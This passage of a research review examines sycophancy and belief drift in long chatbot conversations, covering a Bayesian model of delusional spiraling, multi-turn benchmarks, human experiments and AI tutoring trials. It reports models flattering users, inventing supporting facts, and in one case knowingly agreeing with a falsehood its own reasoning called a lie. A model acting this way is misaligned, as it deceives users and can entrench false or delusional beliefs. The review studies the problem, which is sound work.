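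When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, GPT-5's stated opinion changed in 72.7% of cases. The debates probably had more effect than the reading, although the two covered different questions. The smallest changes could be due to chance.

In conversations with two to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their stated opinions early, while the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who checks only what a model says might conclude too soon that it has stopped changing.

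Models that change their stated opinion during a conversation often start out neutral. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 five-turn conversations in which simulated users brought up a claim. The models took the same position in the first and last turns in only 31.5% of the conversations. In 26.6%, they went from taking no side to agreeing with the claim, probably in part because they deferred to the user.

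### When a model should change

*BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes people who revise a belief because of new evidence from people whose belief drifts because a chatbot keeps nudging them. The same distinction applies to models. The tutor in the algebra lesson was right to give up its false rule when the student tested it with numbers, but it should not give up a correct rule just because a student keeps objecting. One way to tell revision from drift is to put the evidence in a single neutral message in a new conversation. If the model changes its answer there too, the evidence is probably the reason.

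Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each question from the political texts, and Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. They conclude that the texts' general framing influenced the models more than any specific information. But Grok 4 changed its answer just as often when it read only those 200 sentences, so the specific information may have been enough by itself to change its answers.

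Their debate figures also combine good and bad changes. For the risky requests, the researchers paired a model that was willing to answer with one that refused. They counted a shift if the willing model realised the request was harmful and refused too, but also if the other model gave up a justified refusal. Geng and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet was often the one that refused and persuaded its partner. GPT-5's 54.7% therefore measures how easily its answers change, not how often they get worse.

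Whether departing from an instruction is an error depends on who is entitled to change it. The users in the bullet-point task asked for a personal anecdote, which most chatbots should provide. Providing one was an error there only because the system prompt required a formal style in every turn. A model's character can also change for a good reason, such as when it becomes gentler after a user mentions a bereavement. But Qwen's promise to an isolated user would have been wrong even in the first turn.

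## How can a user and a model reinforce each other's mistakes?

A long conversation can change the user's beliefs as well as the model's responses. Suppose a user mentions a suspicion that flu vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot offers a reason to think so, and the user grows a little more confident and states the suspicion more firmly in the next message. If the chatbot supports that message too, a passing doubt can become a firm belief without either side intending it.

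The chatbot's sycophancy drives this loop. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose peers have just humiliated him for believing that the earth is flat. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with him to make him feel better. It can be kind without being sycophantic if it sympathises with him but still insists that the earth is round. Changing one's mind for a good reason is not sycophancy either.

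### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned the loop into a mathematical model. Its user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. In their vaccine example, the truth is that vaccines are safe, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

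1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as news reports. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
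4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In the basic version, the user doesn't know the model is sycophantic and treats every reply as an honest, randomly chosen fact. An alarming report has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. A reassuring report divides them by 1.5. After n more alarming reports than reassuring ones, the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1. A surplus of 11 alarming reports gives odds of 86 to 1, or a 98.9% probability of danger, and a surplus of 12 gives 130 to 1, or 99.2%. For example, 20 alarming reports and 8 reassuring ones make a surplus of 12.

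Her belief then affects what the chatbot tells her next. If her confidence in the danger is p, the next reply is alarming with probability πp + (1−π) × 2/5. The table gives this probability for three chatbots with π = 0.8. The first can invent facts, the second must choose between the two true ones, and the third makes a random claim when the others would flatter her.

| Net alarming replies so far | User's confidence in the danger | Next reply alarming: can invent | True facts only | Random claims |
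|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16% | 21% | 27% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 44% | 48% |
| 4 | 84% | 75% | 53% | 48% |
| 8 | 96% | 85% | 58% | 48% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% | 59% | 48% |

With the first chatbot, a single alarming reply makes the next one more likely to alarm than to reassure. The loop also works in the other direction, so a user who happens to get reassuring replies first soon becomes sure of the truth. Sample conversations from the simulations split between these two outcomes.

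### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, and counted the users who at any point became 99% sure of the false claim. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, for which the chance is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate rose with π and reached 50% at π = 1, where the replies carry no information about the truth and users are equally likely to become convinced of either view.

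Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. But at that level a fully convinced user would still hear reassuring replies 54% of the time, so she would tend to recover if she kept talking. The count includes people who reach 99% only briefly.

Random claims also misled users, but less often than sycophancy did at every π above zero. The last column of the table shows that a random error doesn't become more likely as the user becomes more worried.

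Limiting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer, though their rate still rose with π. The limit helps because the chatbot can't always find a fact that suits the user. With two facts to choose from, at least one points to danger only 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). But the researchers chose two facts for convenience, which makes this remedy look better than it is. With ten facts, the figure would be 99.4%, and a chatbot that searches the web has far more to choose from.

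They also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π from its replies. If the chatbot agrees with everything, she notices and stops learning from it. Spirals were much rarer with this user, and their rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. When they combined the two remedies, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more than one that invented facts, probably because cherry-picked facts look more like honest reporting.

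The unsuspecting user updates her beliefs as an "ideal Bayesian" would, but she starts from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. A reasoner who starts from even odds and whose assumptions are all correct has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. The warned user treats all values of π as equally likely at the start, so her average risk across those values can't exceed 1 in 99 either. Most of the large effect in the simulations therefore comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

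### What the model leaves out

The user in the simulations learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. Outside evidence would protect her much better early on than after she is convinced of the false belief. Suppose she also meets one honest fact elsewhere for every reply she reads. With π = 0.8 and a chatbot that can invent facts, her confidence in the false belief then tends to grow once it passes 65%, instead of 53%. If she is already convinced, she needs almost four outside facts per reply before her confidence tends to fall.

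Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reached a similar result with equations for a belief that changes continuously. They multiply the chatbot's tendency to echo by the user's preference for flattery, so the loop vanishes if either is zero. Below a critical loop strength, a user with no initial leaning returns to uncertainty, and above it the user settles at one of two confident extremes. Strong, genuine evidence can still dislodge a false belief, but in their equations that evidence comes through the chatbot's own searches. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) objects that all the earlier models treat the chatbot as the only influence on the user.

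The chatbot may affect how much outside evidence people seek. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt about a quarter of a standard deviation more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough. If they then don't talk to a friend about it, the assumption of a single source becomes more accurate.

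Other assumptions make the simulated user too easy to mislead. She treats each reply as new evidence, but real chatbots often just repeat what the user said. In the delusional conversations analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 36.3% of chatbot messages summarised what the user had said. A rational person would learn nothing about vaccines from such a summary. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist being misled, but a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot can't be misled by it.

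The value of π is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues take a range of 50% to 70% from SycEval, a 2025 benchmark. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that SycEval labels any change of answer as sycophancy. Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of SycEval's cases, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

### Do current models give in over several turns?

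*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, an early multi-turn test. It has 500 prompts of five turns each, and records when a model first changes sides and how often it changes. The user's turns are scripted, so the objections don't depend on what the model has said.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a simulated user who answers each reply with a new argument for up to 25 turns and never concedes. The table shows the share of questions on which each model had endorsed the user's mistake, separately for 100 questions with a false premise and 100 that assume a stereotype.

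| Model | False premise: by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For false premises, the figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the models got wrong at the outset. A five-turn test clearly misses many failures. But the figures are running totals, so their rise doesn't show that the models became more likely to give in. Of the false-premise questions it hadn't yet given in on, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 34% between turns 6 and 10, but only 7% between turns 21 and 25. The questions left by then may have been the easiest to defend. Also, few real users would argue for 25 turns with a model that keeps disagreeing.

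*FIGS* uses a gentler simulated user, who follows a plan over five turns but adapts to the replies. Eight recent models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations, and about a third of those failures were severe. After the first reply came 94% of the failures, compared with the 80% expected if all five replies were equally risky. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds over turns, but the plans also add pressure with each turn, which may explain part of the rise. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%, so π depends on the instructions as well as on the model.

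In the medical tests of *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models were sycophantic in 2% to 3% of single-turn trials and 6% to 9% of multi-turn trials. Fake sources supplied by the user raised the rate in single-turn trials but lowered it in multi-turn ones, from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several. Perhaps a citation gives the model something specific to dispute.

A long history can also increase agreement when the user isn't arguing with the model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 students, an average of 90 queries each. They asked five models for advice on other people's personal disputes, with and without context from these chats, and checked whether the reply found any fault with the person asking. A short profile of the student, like those chatbots store as "memory", raised uncritical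 agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that involved no real user, so the increase doesn't always come from learning what the user thinks.

Researchers disagree about why models give in. In one *SPINE* conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the lights detect metal, but in turn 12 it agreed with the user, even though it wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where a model gave in, and they infer that the models choose to please the user.

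*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points to another cause. Models followed the same false claims when a source other than the user made them. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer also made little difference to how often they followed a user's false belief, which a wish to please the reader can't explain. The tests used single prompts without sustained pressure, so both accounts may be right in their own setting. The loop requires only that replies lean towards what the user has said, whatever the reason.

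### Do people become more certain?

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a guessing game. They told 557 people that a hidden rule had produced the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and rated their confidence, and an AI then supplied another sequence.

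With an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points, which was reasonable because most people had been wrong. This resembles the mechanism in the simulations, since every sequence was a valid example of the rule and the harm came from how the sequences were selected. However, GPT-5.1 may have been continuing an obvious pattern instead of deferring to the person's guess, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

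The selection of facts seems to matter in political conversations too. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that brief chats with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts produced that effect, while validation mainly made the chats more enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. In the live-chat experiment, the comparison group talked to an AI instructed to treat their actions as unjustified (according to the 2025 preprint), so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the agreement.

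In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared AI advice with no advice, and their results are the strongest evidence against the loop. They had 1,510 people make decisions in 10 of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted this divergence.

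They ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. A chatbot instructed to be more supportive weakened this effect, but still didn't leave people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it and keep the information, much like the warned user in the simulations. In line with this, regular AI users converged more than others did.

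Chats in that experiment lasted about three minutes and nine messages, and each concerned a new decision. The result is also an average, so it could hide a few people who spiralled. Still, it shows that sycophantic wording doesn't necessarily harm decisions, and it gives reason to doubt that the typical user is unsuspecting.

Longer exposure hasn't increased certainty either. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly, and didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. But each session started with a blank chat history, which removed one of the main ways a belief could build up.

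A chatbot can also weaken a firmly held belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly endorsed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that tried to reduce their belief in it. Their belief fell by 12.5 points compared with a control group, while a single tailored message produced a drop of 10.3 points. Most of the effect therefore came from the content of the first message, and further exchanges added little.

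### Which experiments contain the whole loop?

The best-known experiments on human–AI feedback don't involve conversation. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people called 53% of all sets sad. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% sad. A new group then judged 300 sets, seeing the classifier's label after giving each answer, and their rate of "sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. There was no such rise when the experiment was repeated with people in place of the classifier. In a related task, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

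People can therefore absorb an AI's bias through repeated exposure. The full loop also requires the AI to change in response to the person. The classifier's answers never depended on what the person using it believed, and it had learned its bias from different people than those it later influenced.

| Study | Who plays the user | Length | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYCON-Bench | a script | 5 turns | the model only |
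| Jain and colleagues | 38 students, for the history | two weeks of chats, then one tested reply | the model only |
| Tang and colleagues | a program that never concedes | up to 25 turns | the model only |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | a program with a plan | 5 turns | the model; the user adapts within the plan |
| Glickman and Sharot | people | 300 judgements | the person only |
| Batista and Griffiths | people | 3 rounds | both |
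| Conlon and Schwardmann | people | 4 or 5 turns | both |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | people | separate chats over three weeks | both, but the AI starts afresh each time |

The two experiments that let both sides change throughout the conversation run for no more than five turns, while the user in the mathematical model needs at least twelve replies to become 99% sure. Longer loops have been studied mainly in simulation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user, and found that paranoia in either copy increased paranoia in the other. A language model playing a user may be far more suggestible than a person, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that two-way influence fits logs of real delusional chats better than one-way influence does.

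## What does the evidence show for tutoring?

Tutoring should be especially prone to such loops, because students ask for help with things they can't yet check. The most obvious danger is a wrong explanation, such as the false rule for (a+b)² that ended up in a student's homework. A tutor can also misjudge what the student finds difficult, or give away so many answers that the student stops working them out.

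A chat in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell why a student made an error. In the exercise, a dog daycare is enclosing a rectangular yard, x by y, with 500 feet of fencing, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but the participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The participant may not have known how to find the perimeter of a rectangle, or may have misunderstood the gate.

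The AI tutor first asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant correctly wrote 2x + 2y = 500. When it asked what difference the gate made, the participant removed a whole side and went back to x + 2y = 500. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant found the right equation.

A tutor that had attributed the mistake to perimeter from the start might have spent several turns teaching it. The participant would have answered every perimeter question correctly, which would have looked like progress, but would still have got the next gate problem wrong. Giving answers away can mislead a tutor similarly. Once a student starts copying, correct answers are little evidence of understanding, and the tutor may move on to harder material too soon.

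### When the chatbot gives the answers

The best-known trial of AI tutoring found that it can harm learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. It covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers.

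Students with GPT Base solved more practice problems than the textbook group, but on a later exam without it, their grades were 17% lower than that group's. Students with GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm but learned no more than the textbook group.

The usual explanation is that students relied too heavily on GPT Base. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, noted that they often just asked it for the answer. But GPT Base also answered only half the problems correctly. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made arithmetic errors in 8%. Some students may therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

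Comparing the two chatbots doesn't settle this, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and made fewer mistakes than GPT Base, since the researchers had given it the correct solutions. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on school maths, as GPT-5.5 did in Tack and colleagues' tests. Wrong methods are probably a smaller danger now than in 2023, but students can copy from a more accurate chatbot just as easily.

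### Two years with Khanmigo

A much longer trial found small benefits, though the AI may not have caused them. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily maths sessions for students who had fallen behind. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software. Khanmigo was set to give hints and ask questions rather than supply answers.

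Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than the others, and about 0.08 in the second year. These averages include students who improved enough to leave the sessions, 40% of the sample by the last term. The estimated gain from participating for the whole second year was 0.14. Sal Khan emphasises the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy but says it had no part in designing or running the study.

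Oreopoulos and Low point out that students seem to gain about as much from Khan Academy without AI. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so this comparison relies on a separate study and can't show exactly how much Khanmigo added. But students used Khanmigo so little that it probably didn't add much. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, another education news outlet, reported that many of the others were off topic or tried to get Khanmigo to give the answer.

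In January 2026, Khan Academy changed its software so that the tutor's chat opened by itself, but students were no more likely to send messages. The organisation's leaders have said that students often struggled to put their questions into words.

The trial therefore provides very little evidence about long conversations. If Khanmigo tends to build on its own mistakes, it had few chances to do so with most of these students. In a separate experiment with one class, Oreopoulos and other colleagues randomly varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made the next answer more accurate, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

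### Correcting a mistake through conversation

The chat about the dog daycare comes from an experiment in which the AI tutor responded after every attempt. Asher and colleagues recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each tried three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw only the correct answer. A second also read a standard explanation. A third also read a short comment on their own mistake, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth chatted with the same model, which had the correct equation but was told to withhold it and ask Socratic questions, which lead the learner to the answer. If the learner still hadn't found the answer after six replies, the model gave it.

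Everyone then took a test with harder versions of the practice problems and used a six-point scale to rate how helpful the feedback had been.

| Feedback | Test score | Practice time | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 minutes | 4.2 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes | 4.4 |
| Standard explanation and personal comment | 42% | 7.3 minutes | 4.8 |
| Socratic chat | 54% | 13.3 minutes | 5.0 |

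The Socratic group scored nine points, or 0.24 standard deviations, above the average of the two groups that read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the Socratic group had no clear advantage on two other questions that went beyond the practised skills. The chats also took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the other groups might have done as well if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

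This trial follows mistakes within a conversation. The Socratic group made 206 errors on their first attempts and reached the right equation during the chat in 131 of those cases (64%). They recovered with the tutor's help, although some participants might have succeeded if they had only been told to try again. The other groups had no second attempt, so the experiment can't show how many would have.

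However, the learners made the errors, and the tutor had the right answer from the start. The experiment shows that an AI tutor can often correct a student's mistake, but not what happens when the tutor makes one.

Learners also seem to be poor judges of their tutor. People who received any kind of explanation, including the Socratic chats, rated the feedback as clearly more helpful than those who saw only the answer, but they didn't reliably learn more. Adding the personal comments to the standard explanation had no detectable benefit, though participants rated them slightly higher. Students who can't tell which explanations help them may also struggle to tell when one is misleading.

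### More favourable trials

Other trials have found larger benefits, and Oreopoulos and Low summarise several of them. Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-run class. They learned roughly twice as much with the AI, as measured by a test straight afterwards. In eleven schools in Ghana, two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

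AI has also done well with a human tutor in charge. Google DeepMind and Eedi, a maths learning platform, ran a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat with a tutor. In randomly chosen sessions, the tutor wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Students in the AI sessions did at least as well as those with only a human tutor. In another trial, AI suggestions to human tutors raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained most.

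The British trial is good evidence for supervised AI tutoring, but it can't show how an unsupervised tutor's errors would build up, because the expert could remove a mistake before the student saw it and before it entered the conversation that the model's later replies would be based on.

Written hints can help people learn without any conversation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people, in which learning gains were 17% with hints from ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Gains with hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains with ChatGPT's.

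*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that combined results from many studies, found no significant relationship between a programme's length and the benefits of AI. If errors usually built up, those benefits might shrink in longer programmes. The finding is only weak evidence against a build-up, though, because a term-long programme can consist of many short chats that each start afresh.

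### How often are tutors wrong?

A language model tutor can make mistakes even when it has been given the right answer. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. The lecturers had supplied correct solutions, but about 7% of the comments still contained errors, from small technical slips to misleading explanations. The 70 students received an average of 34 comments each, so a typical student would have received two or three with errors. The researchers applied a strict standard, counting anything that might confuse a beginner as an error. They judged each comment separately and did not follow what students did next.

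*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how seven models and two groups of human tutors responded to the same student errors in 296 recorded dialogues. Human annotators had scored whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, explained it and told the student what to do next. The larger models came close to expert tutors on average, but they were less likely to question an answer or ask students to explain their reasoning. The tutor in the dog daycare problem discovered the misunderstanding about the gate by asking such questions. A tutor that rarely asks them may get a high score for a single reply and still miss what the student has misunderstood.

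*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied 900 real conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up for their students or colleagues. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check each conversation for 29 kinds of failure, after comparing its judgements with their own on a sample. The chatbots gave incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations and revealed an answer too early in 8.6%. Much more often, they failed to follow the teacher's plan. In 53.8% of conversations, they skipped a required step, such as asking students for their own attempt.

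One chatbot gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, accounting for roughly 61 of the 77 cases in the whole collection. The early answers are therefore more likely to result from its instructions or the kind of requests it received than from a tendency that grows in every long conversation. In 57% of the conversations with an early answer, the chatbot had also started teaching without first finding out what the student knew.

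Liu and colleagues then wrote extra instructions to prevent six common faults and tested them with 200 college students. The average number of these faults per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. Early answers, which were not among the six, rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 people in each group, that rise could be due to chance, but it's plausible that a chatbot told to ask fewer questions would give away more answers.

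Liu and colleagues recorded only whether each fault occurred in a conversation, not when or how many times, so these figures can't show whether failures become more frequent as a conversation continues.

### What happens in later turns?

*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that sees images of a handwritten solution can help with the next step without going further. For some of the problems, the conversation continued with simulated student questions. GPT-5 kept to the current step in 18% of its replies in the second turn and 9% in the third, while the share of replies that identified the key idea rose slightly, from 87% to 91%. GPT-5 seemed to understand the problem at least as well as before, but it gave away more of the solution.

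The evidence for a decline is weak. The percentages correspond to about 30 of 168 replies and 7 of 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions also changed from turn to turn. GPT-5 never kept to the current step when students asked for a deeper justification, but there were only five such cases. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5 did poorly from the start. Human experts kept to the step in 97% of replies on a separate set of 66 problems. ChatGPT's "study mode", which OpenAI designed for learning, did so in only 11%, compared with 29% for ordinary GPT-4o.

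*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversation length affects a tutor's judgement. Five small open models judged whether a student's answer contained a mistake, reading either the student's last message alone or the whole conversation up to and including it. In a collection of 2,262 examples, three-quarters of the answers were right. The models marked 56% of these right answers as wrong when they saw only the last message, and 80% when they saw the whole conversation.

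With the longer context, the models also caught more of the real mistakes, 79% instead of 57%. But they marked right answers as wrong at almost the same rates. On average, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even with the shorter context, and the longer one mainly made them more likely to call any answer wrong. This may be because a tutoring transcript is full of signs that a student is struggling. In some other collections, every answer was wrong, so the same tendency looked like an improvement.

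In a real lesson, this bias could easily start a chain of errors. A student who is told that a correct answer is wrong may abandon the right method and then make mistakes that seem to justify the tutor's suspicion. But the models in this test read conversations that other tutors had conducted, so the results show an effect of more context, not of the models' own earlier errors.

### Planting a false diagnosis

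To find out how much a wrong diagnosis matters, Lee and colleagues told the five models what misconception a student held, but named the wrong one in some lessons. GPT-5-mini played the student. After the lesson, it tried a problem that the tutor hadn't discussed, and a language model judged its answer.

The simulated students succeeded in 76.6% of lessons when the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 80.8% when it had a false one, and 78.5% when it had none. These differences could all be due to chance. Without tutoring, the students solved only 6.6%, so the lessons did change their behaviour.

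A wrong diagnosis could still harm a real student. In this experiment, the tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the judge may have missed differences between good and bad lessons. The use of a simulated student may also explain the result. GPT-5-mini can do school algebra, so almost any sensible lesson might have been enough for it to stop imitating a misconception, whereas a real student doesn't already know the correct method. But Lee and colleagues found that some simulated students were much harder to teach than others, which suggests that not all of them recovered automatically.

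The false diagnoses weren't very far from the truth. They might replace one conceptual misunderstanding with another, for example, but not with a procedural slip. Larger errors might have done more harm. The small models would often make wrong diagnoses themselves, since the best of them picked the right misconception from a list of 55 in only 54.5% of cases.

### How the score depends on the marking

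Even a simple success rate can be hard to interpret because it can depend heavily on how the lessons are marked. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues marked the same 2,250 simulated lessons in three ways. Students passed the final problem in 42.1% of lessons when their answer had to match the expected text exactly, 45.8% when a program looked for the right number, and 81.3% when a language model judged whether they had understood. The choice of tutor made much less difference, with success rates ranging from 77.8% to 84.4% across the five tutors when the language model was the judge.

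Exact matching was too strict. Human annotators reviewed 100 of the clearer dialogues and passed 88% of the students, close to the language model judge's 89%, while exact matching passed only 52%. But the judge also gave credit for a paraphrase or sound reasoning, and in 727 lessons it passed a student whose answer had failed both automatic checks. Such a student may have understood the idea and still be unable to use it reliably in the next exercise. A study of how errors compound needs to know both whether the student understood and whether the answer was right, because a wrong result can spread even if the reasoning behind it was mostly right.

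### Which studies follow errors from turn to turn?

Most of this research measures how much people learned on average or how good individual replies were. The two studies that come closest to measuring how errors build up used simulated students or recorded dialogues.

| Study | Learners | Main measure | Does it track errors over turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | nearly 1,000 students | exam grades | no |
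| Oreopoulos and Low | students in 18 schools | maths scores each term | no |
| LearnLM and Eedi trial | 165 students | performance after tutoring | no |
| Asher and colleagues | 400 adults | test scores | learners' errors only |
| Herklotz and colleagues | 70 students | errors in single comments | no |
| Abdulsalam and Aroyehun | none; recorded dialogues | quality of single replies | no |
| Liu and colleagues | users of 35 chatbots | faults per conversation | no |
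| Yang and colleagues | simulated | replies that keep to the current step | yes, for GPT-5 in two turns |
| Lee and colleagues | recorded and simulated | misjudged answers; success after a lesson | effect of context length only |

Errors could build up badly in a few lessons even when the average result is good. If this lowered the score of one student in 20 by a full standard deviation, the group's average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. The experiment by Asher and colleagues could not have reliably detected a loss that small, because the margin of error on the benefit of Socratic chats was about 0.24 standard deviations either way.

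Researchers could test this more directly by planting a false explanation in some randomly chosen lessons and recording whether students noticed it, used it in their next answer and still believed it at the end. Lee and colleagues used simulated students partly because they thought it would be irresponsible to give tutors false diagnoses of real students who were struggling. Planting a false explanation would be easier to justify with adult volunteers, like those in the fencing experiment, if the researchers corrected the error before the volunteers left.

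## In conversations marked by delusion, who influenced whom?

Researchers may be able to justify planting a false explanation in an algebra lesson, but not deliberately feeding someone's delusion. The best evidence on delusional spirals, in which a user's confidence in a false belief grows over many turns, therefore comes from people who have already been through one. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore, Ashish Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who reported psychological harm.

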